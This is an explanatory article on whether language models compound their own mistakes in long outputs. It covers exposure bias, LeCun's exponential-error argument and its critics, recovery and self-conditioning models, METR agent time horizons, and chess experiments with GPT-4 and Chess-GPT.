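# Do language models build on their own mistakes and drift off course in long outputs?

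## What does it mean for a language model to continue from its own mistake?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of a text. Chat assistants and coding agents run on such models, and nearly all of them write one small piece at a time. Each piece depends on all the text before it, including what the model itself wrote, so a wrong piece becomes part of the input for the rest. Researchers have argued since 2015 about how much harm this does. The model might continue as though the mistake were true, make further mistakes more often, or drift into text unlike anything in its training data, but it might also recover.

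### How a model writes

The pieces, called tokens, are common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a separate rule then picks one. The rule may always take the most probable token, or it may draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling. The program adds the chosen token to the end of the text and repeats the computation on the longer text until a special token marks the end. This process is called autoregressive generation. The prefix is all the text so far at a given point in the process, including the model's own output.

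The computation is the same fixed function at every step. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, spells out the consequence: the model keeps no hidden record of people, objects or plans beside the text, so anything like a concept or a strategy has to arise again from the tokens each time. (Real systems do store intermediate results, but only to save work. The tokens determine them.)

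Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.80 and Sydney 0.15. If Sydney is sampled, the model continues from "The capital of Australia is Sydney". Nothing in that text shows that Sydney was the less likely choice. The output might continue "where Parliament sits beside the harbour", a second false statement that builds on the first. It might continue "a city of about five million people", which is true of Sydney but doesn't correct the mistake. Or it might continue "no, sorry, Canberra". Which continuation is most likely depends on the model and its training.

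In this example, the model gave the right answer the highest probability, but sampling picked a wrong one. Another model might give Sydney a probability of 0.60, in which case even always choosing the most probable token would produce the mistake.

### Why a model's own output may be strange to it

Basic training never puts a model in this position. It supplies a real text, and the model predicts each token from the real tokens before it. Training then adjusts the model to reduce the loss

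L = −Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁),

where wₜ is the token at position t in the real text and p is the probability that the model gave it. Take the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which lies inland". A model that gives Canberra 0.80 pays a small penalty, −log 0.80 or about 0.22, and for the next prediction the prefix says Canberra anyway. The model never has to carry on from Sydney. The name for this method is teacher forcing, and Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, credit it to a 1989 paper by Williams and Zipser.

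During generation, no real text replaces the model's mistakes in the prefix. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) called this difference between training and generation "exposure bias", because training exposes the model only to real data and never to its own predictions. People now use the term for both the mismatch and the harm they attribute to it, which causes some confusion. Nobody disputes the mismatch, which follows from how teacher forcing works, but experiments are needed to determine how much harm it does.

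The mismatch comes from the training method, not from writing token by token. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) distinguishes exposure bias, which a change in training may reduce, from faults in the form of the model itself. Modern chat models are trained on some of their own output in later stages, where they generate whole answers and receive scores for them.

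A model's own output might be out of distribution, meaning unlike its training data, for a few reasons. Sampling sometimes draws an improbable token, and over thousands of draws this is close to certain. The model's probabilities also only approximate how people write. Finally, an author who writes Sydney instead of Canberra often corrects it before publication, so the training text has fewer examples of what follows such a mistake than of the correct sentence. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) describes how an early mistake can take the model into a state it never encountered in training, where it has not learned what to do and makes more bad choices.

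Not every mistake is out of distribution, though. People also confuse Sydney with Canberra in writing, and the training data may well include examples of how such texts continue. A mistake is a problem if the patterns the model learned from real prefixes no longer give good predictions on the prefix that contains it. Novelty alone isn't enough to cause this, since almost any long paragraph is new.

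### Four different claims

The claim that language models build on their own mistakes may mean any of four things. One output can show all four, which is probably why people easily confuse them, but each can also occur without the others.

Error accumulation is the growing chance of at least one mistake as an output gets longer. It happens even when mistakes don't affect each other. Suppose a model answers 200 unrelated quiz questions in one output, each with a 1% chance of error regardless of what came before. The chance that it answers all of them correctly is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, even though it is no more likely to get question 200 wrong than question 1. Suppose also that its wrong answers are ones human contestants give, and that it retracts each of them on the next line. The output then looks ordinary and the model catches every mistake, but longer outputs still contain more mistakes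 on average.

Self-conditioning is a rise in a model's error rate caused by its own earlier errors. For example, a model might be converting a recipe to metric units and have to decide in the first line whether "T" means tablespoon or teaspoon. Nine times in ten it chooses correctly and makes no mistakes. One time in ten it writes 5 ml instead of 15 ml, and then gets every later spoonful wrong too. This is self-conditioning, because the first mistake causes the later ones. It is not error accumulation, because the chance of a mistake stays at 10% even if the recipe is twice as long. Human cooks confuse the two spoons often enough that the resulting text is not unusual, and the model may even remark at the end that "T" perhaps meant tablespoon.

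Arora and colleagues express the difference between these two ideas with a formula from imitation learning, the study of how machines learn by copying an expert. Let ε be the model's average error per token on real prefixes, and T the length of the output. If earlier errors don't cause later ones, the total error is Tε. In the worst case, where the error rate climbs with every step, the total can reach T²ε. With ε at 0.001 and T at 100, these totals are 0.1 and 10. They use "accumulation" only for growth faster than Tε, so a model could show no accumulation in their sense and still fail more often on longer outputs, as in the quiz.

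A model's output can drift away from the training distribution without containing a mistake. For example, a fifty-page guide to garden birds could be accurate throughout, yet have exactly four sentences in every paragraph and open each paragraph with the bird's weight. Hardly anyone writes like that, but the guide contains no error that could lead to more errors or go unnoticed.

A commenter under *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* described drift mathematically, treating human writing and the model as two random processes. For text that the model produces, let D be the average amount per token by which the model's log-probability exceeds the one that human writing would give (the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two). Over n tokens the gap grows to nD. If D is 0.01, a text of 100 tokens is typically about 2.7 times as probable under the model as under human writing,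 and a text of 1,000 tokens about 22,000 times. So even a small, constant mismatch is enough to make a long text, taken whole, very improbable as human writing. The commenter concluded that the model must generalise far beyond its training data to stay coherent. The post's author objected that the text doesn't need to be a near-copy of a human sequence. Each step only needs to make sense given the ones before, and the growing gap doesn't show whether it does. The objection seems right, because the same arithmetic applies to the bird guide, where every sentence is fine.

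The remaining claim is that the model fails to recognise its error, which can happen even when the error leads to no others. For example, a model might date a letter Monday when the date fell on a Tuesday, then confirm the date when the user asks whether it is right. People often make this slip, and nothing in the body of the letter depends on the weekday, so the mistake doesn't make other errors more likely.

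Recovery means returning to correct output after a mistake, whether or not the output acknowledges it. This can happen without recognition, as in the letter. The recipe is an example of recognition without recovery, because it includes a remark about tablespoons but leaves the wrong quantities in place.

### Where the debate comes from

The 2015 papers studied recurrent neural networks, an older design than the one behind today's chat models, and short outputs such as image captions and translated sentences. Both teams blamed teacher forcing, and both fed the model some of its own output during training. Bengio and colleagues chose at random, at each token, whether to give the model the real previous word or one of its own, and they used its own more often as training went on. They called this scheduled sampling. On image captions, it raised a standard score for overlap with human captions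 from 28.8 to 30.6. Substituting random words for the real ones also raised the score slightly, to 29.2, so some of the gain may not have come from training on the model's own mistakes.

Ranzato and colleagues found a flaw in the method. Suppose the real sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far produced "I took a walk". The next training target is still the fifth word of the real sentence, "walk", so the model learns to write "walk" twice. They instead scored the whole finished output and used reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, to raise the score.

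Researchers widely accepted that exposure bias made outputs worse as they got longer, but they proposed cures for it much more often than they measured it. Those who did measure it disagreed. In *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) doubted that the distortion grows along the output, but Arora and colleagues later argued that it does.

Yann LeCun, a well-known machine-learning researcher at New York University and Meta, brought the argument to a wider public. He presented it on 24 March 2023 at NYU's public debate *Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (2023). In his slides for a lecture at MIT that July, LeCun (2023), *Objective-Driven AI*, he wrote that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed" (LLM stands for large language model). Below that line he gave a formula in which the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially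 with its length. In the terms above, the formula describes error accumulation and assumes that no output ever recovers, but it does not include self-conditioning.

*Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* quotes at length a fuller argument for LeCun's conclusion by a LessWrong user called Razied. Razied wrote that each sampled token takes the model slightly further outside its training distribution. At some point the model writes something false, for instance about a game of chess, and conditions everything after that on the false statement. This account combines drift, self-conditioning and an unrecognised error, and ends with LeCun's formula as if it summed up all three. One reader replied that models can revise a wrong answer while reasoning step by step. The response was that this refutes the claim that the chance of factual error keeps rising, but not the claim that models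 drift. Later in the thread, the argument's defender had grown "less and less convinced" that the models were doomed, and expected that some abilities, including grammar, would never break down, however long the output.

LeCun has continued to make the claim. The same slide appears in LeCun (2024), *Objective-Driven AI*, a Harvard lecture, and PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he repeated it in September 2025. Miranda's *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (May 2026) still treated the matter as open. On this view, the algebra is correct, but whether real systems make errors in the way the formula assumes still needs testing.

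## Does a small error rate doom every long output?

LeCun's formula takes only a few lines to derive. Let e be the chance that a given token is a mistake, and suppose it is the same for every token, whatever happened at the others. One token is free of mistakes with probability 1 − e, two tokens with probability (1 − e)², and an output of n tokens with probability

P(no mistakes) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

At e = 1%, an output of 100 tokens, or about 75 English words, has about a 37% chance of containing no mistakes. That chance halves every 69 tokens, and at 1,000 tokens it is about 1 in 23,000. For small e the half-life is roughly 0.69/e tokens, so at an error rate of 0.1% it is about 690. Razied, whose argument *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* quotes, found this discouraging because halving the error rate would be a great achievement but would only double the length of output that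 a model could manage.

Miranda names three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and nothing repairs an error. The argument depends much more on some of these than on others.

### Errors that depend on each other

Independence looks like the weakest of the three, since every token depends on the ones before it. But the formula barely needs it. Let eₜ be the chance of a mistake at token t when there has been none so far. By the chain rule of probability,

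P(no mistakes) = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₙ),

however strongly the tokens depend on each other. If eₜ is 1% throughout, this is the same formula again. What happens after the first mistake makes no difference, because by then the output has already failed to be flawless.

The assumption of a constant rate matters more. Suppose half of all prompts are easy, with an error rate of 0.1% per token, and half are hard, with a rate of 1.9%. The average is still 1%, but 53% of 100-token outputs are flawless, compared with 37% if every prompt had a 1% rate. At 1,000 tokens, 18% are flawless instead of practically none, and nearly all of those come from easy prompts. When the two kinds are pooled, the error rate falls from 1% at the first token to about 0.35% among outputs with no mistakes in their first 100 tokens, even though it stays constant within each output.

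### Recovery

LeCun's conclusion depends most on the assumption that mistakes are permanent. As an alternative, Miranda suggests a model with two states, on course and off course, and some chance of returning from the second to the first. Suppose an output that is on course has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, and one that is off course has a 20% chance of recovering. Over time the two flows balance. If x is the share of outputs that are off course,

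0.01(1 − x) = 0.20x,

so x is 0.01/0.21, or about 4.8%. The share gets close to this within twenty steps and stays there however long the output runs. A text of 1,000 steps goes off course nine or ten times, for about five steps each time, and has a 95% chance of being on course at the end. The chance that it never goes off course is still 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰.

Whether a small error rate ruins a long output therefore depends on what the reader needs from it. A reader who wants only the answer on the last line faces about a 5% risk of getting a wrong one. LeCun's formula applies when the reader needs every clause of a long contract to be right the first time.

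In a comment on *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern called LeCun "trivially wrong" and objected that models can revise a wrong answer. His evidence was inner monologue, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The chance that its current answer is wrong can then rise and fall again, so it doesn't always increase with length.

This does refute the assumption that mistakes are permanent. In the two-state model, it shows that the recovery rate is above zero, but not how high it is. With a recovery rate of 1% per step instead of 20%, the output would be off course half the time, and with 0.1%, 91% of the time. Gwern's reply also doesn't change the chance of a flawless text.

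Recovery can also come from outside the model. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse a procedure that splits a task into N steps and checks the result of each before going on. If the check rejects a result, the model tries that step again, up to R times, and if every try fails the whole task stops. Let ρ be the share of attempts that the check rejects, and α the share of accepted results that are wrong. The chance of getting through all the steps correctly is then at least

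[(1 − ρᴿ)(1 − α)]ᴺ.

The proof uses the chain rule as above, so the steps don't have to be independent. In a hypothetical example with 100 steps and up to twelve tries at each, the check rejects half of all attempts, and one in 5,000 accepted results is wrong. The lower bound on the probability of completing every step correctly is then above 95.6%, and the task takes fewer than 200 attempts on average.

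The bound has the same form as LeCun's formula, with a smaller error rate. More tries make it less likely that the task stops early, but they do nothing about wrong results that pass the check. For a guaranteed 95% success rate over 100 steps, α has to be below about 0.05%, and over 1,000 steps below about 0.005%. So checking helps a great deal, but longer tasks need better checks. (This is a worst-case guarantee. A system that can also repair a wrong result after accepting it may do better.)

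### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Self-conditioning works in the other direction. Suppose the error rate starts at q, and each mistake already in the text adds c to it. Averaged over many outputs, the error rate at token t is q plus c times the average number of earlier mistakes, which works out as

q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹.

With q and c both at 1%, the error rate is 1% at the first token and about 2.7% at the hundredth. An output of 100 tokens then has 1.7 mistakes on average instead of 1. The formula can't hold indefinitely, since it gives a rate above 100% at token 464, but it illustrates how the effect builds up. The chance of a flawless output is still 37%, because self-conditioning only begins once there is a mistake. LeCun's formula gives only that chance, so it can't show the effect. Two models could have the same chance of a flawless page, but when they do make a mistake, one might make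 just that one while the other fills the rest of the page with errors. The size of c in real models has to be measured by experiment.

Imitation learning supplies a worst case. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that the cost of a copying machine's errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose a machine learns to drive by watching an expert who never leaves the road, and it makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is on the road. Once it is on the verge, it has no examples to follow, so in the worst case every later step is wrong as well. A first mistake at step t out of T then costs T − t + 1 steps. Adding this up over all the steps gives at most

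εT(T + 1)/2.

Suppose the model has a 0.001 chance (ε) of making a mistake at each step, and every step after a mistake is also wrong. An output of 100 steps (T) will then contain about 5 wrong steps on average. This is half the T²ε that Arora and colleagues use, because a mistake can only spoil the steps that come after it, which on average is about half the output. The number of wrong steps grows with roughly the square of the length even if the chance of a new mistake stays constant, because the model never recovers from the first one.

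This bound is a worst case that some tasks reach, but the proof doesn't show that writing is one of them. Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed in 2024 that the squared growth isn't inevitable, even for a machine that learns only from recorded demonstrations. They compared whole sequences instead of single steps. Suppose the total score for an attempt lies between 0 and R, and the probabilities that the machine and the expert assign to any set of whole sequences differ by at most δ. Their average scores then differ by at most Rδ, with no extra factor for length. Training with the logarithmic loss, the kind language models use, reduces δ. If the expert follows one fixed rule at every step and the machine can represent that rule, the number of demonstrations it needs doesn't have to grow with the length of the task.

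It's unclear how much this result should reassure us about language models. Its strongest version doesn't apply to human writers, because they don't follow a fixed rule. The result also concerns how much training data a model needs. It doesn't help a model that already has a fixed error rate per token, because δ then grows with length. But it does show that training on other people's text doesn't necessarily lead to quadratic growth by itself.

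*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* by Majumdar (2026) gives a more pessimistic proof, specifically for language models, that the chance of an acceptable output falls at least exponentially with length. Drift from earlier errors makes it fall faster, and a verifier that detects a deviation and puts the text back on course reduces the decline caused by drift. But the proof assumes that the chance of a new unacceptable error never drops below some fixed amount. It also assumes that later tokens never bring an output closer to a correct one, which rules out recovery by the model itself. Anyone who rejects LeCun's formula because models correct themselves will reject this second assumption too.

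Majumdar also argues that code should suffer less from drift than poetry, because tokens in code depend mostly on their neighbours, while a poem has to hold together as a whole. But the proof doesn't rule out code doing just as badly. It gives only a lower limit for code and an upper limit for poetry on the factor by which drift reduces success, and both limits shrink exponentially with length.

### Does sampled text become impossible as human text?

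Razied's second argument in *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* doesn't mention mistakes at all. It starts from D, the divergence per token between the model and human writing, and adds a claim about entropy. The entropy H of a source of text is its average surprise per token, the mean of −log p. A typical human text of n tokens has a probability of about exp(−nH(human)) as human writing. A typical text sampled from the model has a probability of about exp(−n(D + H(model))), also as human writing. The second is smaller than the first by a factor of exp(−nτ), where

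τ = D + H(model) − H(human).

D is never negative. Razied argued that the model's entropy must also exceed that of human text, because human text is the output of a perfect model with unlimited context, and extra context can only reduce uncertainty. He concluded that τ is positive and sampled text becomes exponentially improbable.

The step about entropy is wrong in general. It holds for a model whose only defect is a short memory, but a model's entropy also depends on how one samples from it. At a low temperature, a setting that favours the most probable tokens even more than the model's own probabilities do, the output can be far less varied than human text. For example, suppose human writing is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and the model always produces heads. The model's entropy is zero, the coin's is 0.325, and D is 0.105, so τ is about −0.22. A run of 100 heads is 9¹⁰ (about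 3.5 billion) times as probable under the coin as any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails.

But the example also shows that Razied was partly right, because nobody would take 100 heads in a row for typical tosses of that coin. The run is about 38,000 times as probable under the always-heads source as under the coin, and this ratio keeps growing with length. The same happens with sampled text as long as D stays above zero, so a long text does become easy to tell apart from human writing. That doesn't mean the text is improbable, let alone wrong.

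Rotatingpaguro, who wrote the post, gave two more reasons for thinking that only the individual steps need to make sense. The first was that multiplying many probabilities almost always produces exponential factors, so their presence means little. The second was that if human thought patterns fit into a finite stretch of text, a model that can read a longer stretch only needs to keep improving its next-token probabilities. Razied replied that good output on improbable input is exactly what he meant by generalisation, and that he would still be somewhat surprised to see it happen to that degree. By this point the two disagreed about how well neural networks generalise, which can't be determined from the calculation.

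### Do all tokens matter equally?

A different objection to LeCun's formula is that most tokens hardly matter. In "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the city is a decision and "of" is not. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, divide the tokens of an output into k key tokens, which depend on distant context or on knowledge of the world, and n − k others, which grammar and nearby words mostly settle. Each group has its own error rate:

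P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

They argue that e_non approaches zero as context builds up, and that k, the number of decisions, grows more slowly than n. Reliability would then depend on how k grows. The table shows this for an output of 10,000 tokens, with e_key set at 1% and errors in the other tokens ignored.

| Growth of k | Key tokens in 10,000 | Chance of no key mistake |
|---|---|---|
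| 9% of n | 900 | 0.01% |
| √n | 100 | 37% |
| natural logarithm of n | about 9 | 91% |
| stops at 20 | 20 | 82% |

However, the evidence best supports the first row. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement in which about 9% of the tokens in natural text depend noticeably on distant context. A fixed percentage of n grows in proportion to n, so the decline is still exponential, with a half-life of about 770 tokens instead of 69. They hypothesize slower growth, reasoning that even a book-length argument needs only a limited number of critical decisions. As support, they cite a system that discards 99% of its context with little loss of accuracy. But that result is about how much a model needs to read, and is little evidence of how many of the tokens it writes could go wrong.

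The error rate on the other tokens also has to fall quickly enough. If it falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the token's position, the chance of a flawless output still goes to zero, though slowly. If it falls in proportion to 1/t², the chance levels off above zero.

Arbuzov and colleagues also cite majority voting, where a model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is chosen. This raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17.9 percentage points. Uniform compounding of errors could produce such a gain, although they say it couldn't. If 37% of the answers are right and the rest are scattered over dozens of different wrong numbers, the right answer will usually win the vote. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark, and that their curves are based on supporting evidence and haven't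 been fitted to data.

Their account of what a key mistake does is probably more useful than the formula. A mistake in an unimportant token has no lasting effect, but a wrong key token commits the output to a different meaning. Later tokens then fit that meaning, so the result is fluent but wrong. Errors would therefore come in clusters, as we would expect if models continue as though their mistakes were true.

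### What the success rates of agents suggest

The best-known data on how success varies with task length come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a task. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR estimated this horizon by running each model about eight times on each task and fitting a curve for the chance of success against the logarithm of the human time.

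Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that an exponential curve like LeCun's fitted METR's early results about as well as the more complicated one METR used. On this curve, an agent has a constant risk of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task, so its 50% horizon is a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds half the time at one hour succeeds a quarter of the time at two. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, METR estimated horizons of 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that agents at the time were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

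Humans did better on long tasks than a constant risk of failure would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies about 6% on twelve-hour tasks, but their actual success rate on those was above 20%. Perhaps people are better at repairing their mistakes. However, Ord pointed out that METR had pooled people of different ability, and pooling alone makes the risk appear to fall, as with the easy and hard prompts.

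Ord has since changed his mind about the agents. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a slightly more general curve. If T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)ᵏ),

where this k has nothing to do with the number of key tokens. At k = 1 the risk is constant, and below 1 it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates came out below 1 for every model, mostly near 0.6, and at about 0.37 for humans. On a task ten times as long as its 50% horizon, an agent with constant risk would succeed 0.1% of the time, an agent with k at 0.6 about 6% of the time, and a human about 20%.

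The new curve predicts lower reliability on short tasks. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would reach 99% reliability on tasks of about 52 seconds if the risk were constant, but only on tasks of about 3 seconds if k is 0.6. METR's type of curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long, so Ord now calls these horizons "deeply uncertain". This uncertainty matters because a lot of useful work needs about 99% reliability.

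The data can't show whether the risk falls because agents recover. They record whether an agent completed tasks of various lengths, not when it went wrong within a task, and some long tasks are probably easier per minute than others. Ord had already warned in 2025 that such a mix could make the risk appear to fall even if it is constant within each task.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a 180-fold increase. If each model's risk of failure per minute stays constant during a task, that risk fell by the same factor between the two models, or about seven and a half halvings. Razied was right that halving the error rate only doubles the length, but he considered one halving an outstanding feat, and on this estimate there has been one about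 every five months.

METR published its newest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing a report by The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) says that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Suppose an agent writes a million tokens during such a task and succeeds half the time. Under LeCun's formula, fewer than one token in a million could then be a fatal mistake. Either fatal mistakes are that rare or agents repair most of their mistakes along the way, and a success rate alone can't show which.

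These figures warrant caution. Lee reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and a METR researcher called the measurement "extremely noisy". The November update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and the results were mixed. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

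The choice of tasks matters even more for judging the effect of errors. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of how its original tasks differ from real work: all of the tasks can be scored automatically, and very few are "punishing". An agent that breaks something can often fix it and try again, so the horizons measure error and recovery together, under conditions that favour recovery. They are less informative about work where the first serious mistake can't be undone.

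Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents manage much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks, and cites OpenAI's records of its own research. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives the success rates as 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. In March they were 23% and 13%. These rates are indeed far below what a horizon of a working week would suggest, but they fall more slowly with task length than they would if the risk of failure were constant. Under a constant risk, doubling the length would square the chance of success, taking 46% down to about 21% and 23% down to about 5%.

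Again, this may have little to do with recovery. The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. Staff may also choose different kinds of tasks for long jobs than for short ones.

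## What happens when a model misreads a chess position and keeps writing?

*Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* quotes a comment by Razied, whose main example of a model building on its own mistake is ChatGPT playing a chess game and commenting on it as it goes. Razied says it will at some point write something like "the queen was captured" about a queen that is still on the board. Chess books don't contain that kind of mistake, so the text no longer resembles the training data. The model then continues as though the queen were gone and ends up playing nonsensical moves.

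Chess suits this question because anyone can check the facts. The moves so far determine the position, and a short program can list every legal next move. Different sequences of moves can also lead to the same position, so a researcher can change the text a model reads without changing the problem it has to solve.

### A game against GPT-4

Later in the same thread, Razied posted a game in which GPT-4 played Black against Stockfish, a chess engine that chooses moves by searching ahead. Each prompt contained all the moves so far and instructions to analyse the position, suggest three good legal moves, choose one, check that it was legal and replace it if not.

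Chess notation names each square by a letter for its column and a number for its row. R stands for a rook, x for a capture and + for check, and three dots after a move number mean the move is Black's. If two rooks could go to the same square, an extra letter shows which one moves, so "Rcd8" means the rook on the c column goes to d8.

Replaying the game shows that Black's first 24 moves were all legal. On move 22, White's bishop took a rook on c8 and Black's other rook took the bishop (22...Rxc8), which left Black with one rook. Two moves later GPT-4 wrote 24...Rcd8. The "c" is needed only if a second black rook could also move to d8. The move is also a blunder, since White's rook on d1 attacks d8 and no other black piece protects that square. A second black rook on f8 would protect d8 and make the move reasonable. So both the notation and the blunder fit a position in which Black has an extra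 rook.

White took the rook (25.Rxd8+). GPT-4 wrote that Black had another rook on c8 and that the position was still fairly balanced. In fact, White had two rooks against Black's knight, with material otherwise equal. GPT-4 suggested taking White's rook with the king, the queen or a rook. All three captures were illegal, because the king was three squares away, the queen on c6 didn't attack d8, and Black had no rooks left. Black had four legal replies (Kh7, Bf8, Ne8 and Qe8), and GPT-4 listed none of them. It chose the capture with the nonexistent rook and wrote that it was legal.

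This looks a lot like what Razied described, but the errors don't fit one false position. The extra letter in "Rcd8" suggests a second rook somewhere other than c8. The commentary instead puts one on c8, the square the real rook had just left, and says that capturing with the other rook would isolate it. If the model had carried a single false fact forward, its errors should have been more consistent.

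Perhaps GPT-4 had trouble working out the position from a long list of moves, and would have had the same trouble if someone else had played Black. One could test this by changing "Rcd8" to the correct "Rd8" in the prompt and seeing whether the errors disappear. Without that test, the game is one anecdote from 2023 that fits either explanation.

Another commenter in the thread found that an older version of ChatGPT could misread a position even when the prompt contained no mistake. The commenter described a row of the board as "3 empty squares on a8 b8 c8, then a white rook R on d8" and asked where the rook was. The model was right one time out of ten. When the prompt said "three empty squares" without naming them, the model was right six times out of ten.

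### Playing on after random moves

More systematic evidence comes from Chess-GPT, a pair of small language models described in Adam Karvonen's *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024). Karvonen trained them to predict the next character in records of 16 million chess games from the website Lichess. The models had no built-in knowledge of the rules. The better one played at an Elo rating of about 1500, roughly the strength of an average club player.

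Karvonen used probes to find out what the models had learned. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict some fact from the numbers a network computes partway through its work. One set of probes identified which piece stood on each square, and another classified the players as weak (rated below 1550) or strong (above 2050). The skill probe was right for 90.5% of players in normal games.

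In *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen started games with 20 random moves before letting the models play. The larger model's win rate against Stockfish's weakest level fell from about 70% to 17%. The unusual moves might have caused the model to misread the position. Alternatively, it might have read the position correctly but played badly because its task is to predict how the game continues, and people who open with random moves are usually weak players.

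A reader raised a different objection, that random openings might even out the odds between any two players, so that the stronger one wins less often regardless of what it understands. Karvonen tested this by playing Stockfish at level 2 against Stockfish at level 0, with 5,000 games in each condition. The stronger version won 81.2% of games both from the normal start and after 20 random moves, and 77.9% after 40. In a second pairing, the stronger side did slightly better after 20 random moves than from the normal start. The stronger version always played White, which may have helped it, but the objection doesn't seem to explain a fall to 17%.

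The skill probe supported the second explanation, since it classified 99.4% of the players in games with random openings as weak. Karvonen then tried to change the model's play. He averaged the model's internal numbers over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 by weak ones, and used the difference between the two averages as a "skill" direction. He added this direction to the model's internal numbers, or subtracted it from them, while the model played. The table gives the win rates over 30,000 games in total.

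| Model and opening | Unchanged | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Larger model, 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| Smaller model, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| Smaller model, 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Adding skill made little difference from the normal start, but after random moves it recovered about half of what the larger model had lost, so at least that half wasn't due to an inability to play better. This fits the idea that a language model treats clumsy text as the work of a careless author. The other half is harder to explain. Karvonen's method is crude, and too large a change makes the model output random characters, so a better method might recover more. The model might also represent the positions of some pieces incorrectly. The reader who raised the objection suggested measuring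 how clearly the model represents the board after random moves, but Karvonen's post doesn't report that measurement.

Karvonen's best board probe is 99.2% accurate, but a commenter under *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* pointed out that this figure is per square. With 64 squares on a board, that is about one wrong square in every two positions. Some of those errors may come from the probe rather than the model.

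Karvonen also ran an experiment similar to Razied's missing queen. He erased the piece that the model was about to move from its internal representation of the board, then checked which moves it chose instead. For the larger model, this raised the share of moves that would be legal on a board without that piece from 40.5% to 92.0%. This supports Razied's claim that a model continues from a false position, but the next move was usually legal for that position, not nonsense. Karvonen tested only one move at a time, and he changed the model's internal representation rather than the text.

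### The same position by a different route

Random moves change both the position and the history that leads to it. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, changed only the history. He gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct chess puzzles from real games, and used a program to find legal but very implausible sequences of moves that led to the same positions. The model solved half as many puzzles with the implausible histories as with the real ones.

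Uneven positions can't explain this result, because the positions were identical. Carlini suggested the same two explanations, that the model may adapt to players who seem weak or that the strange moves may make it track the board less accurately. His results don't show which is right.

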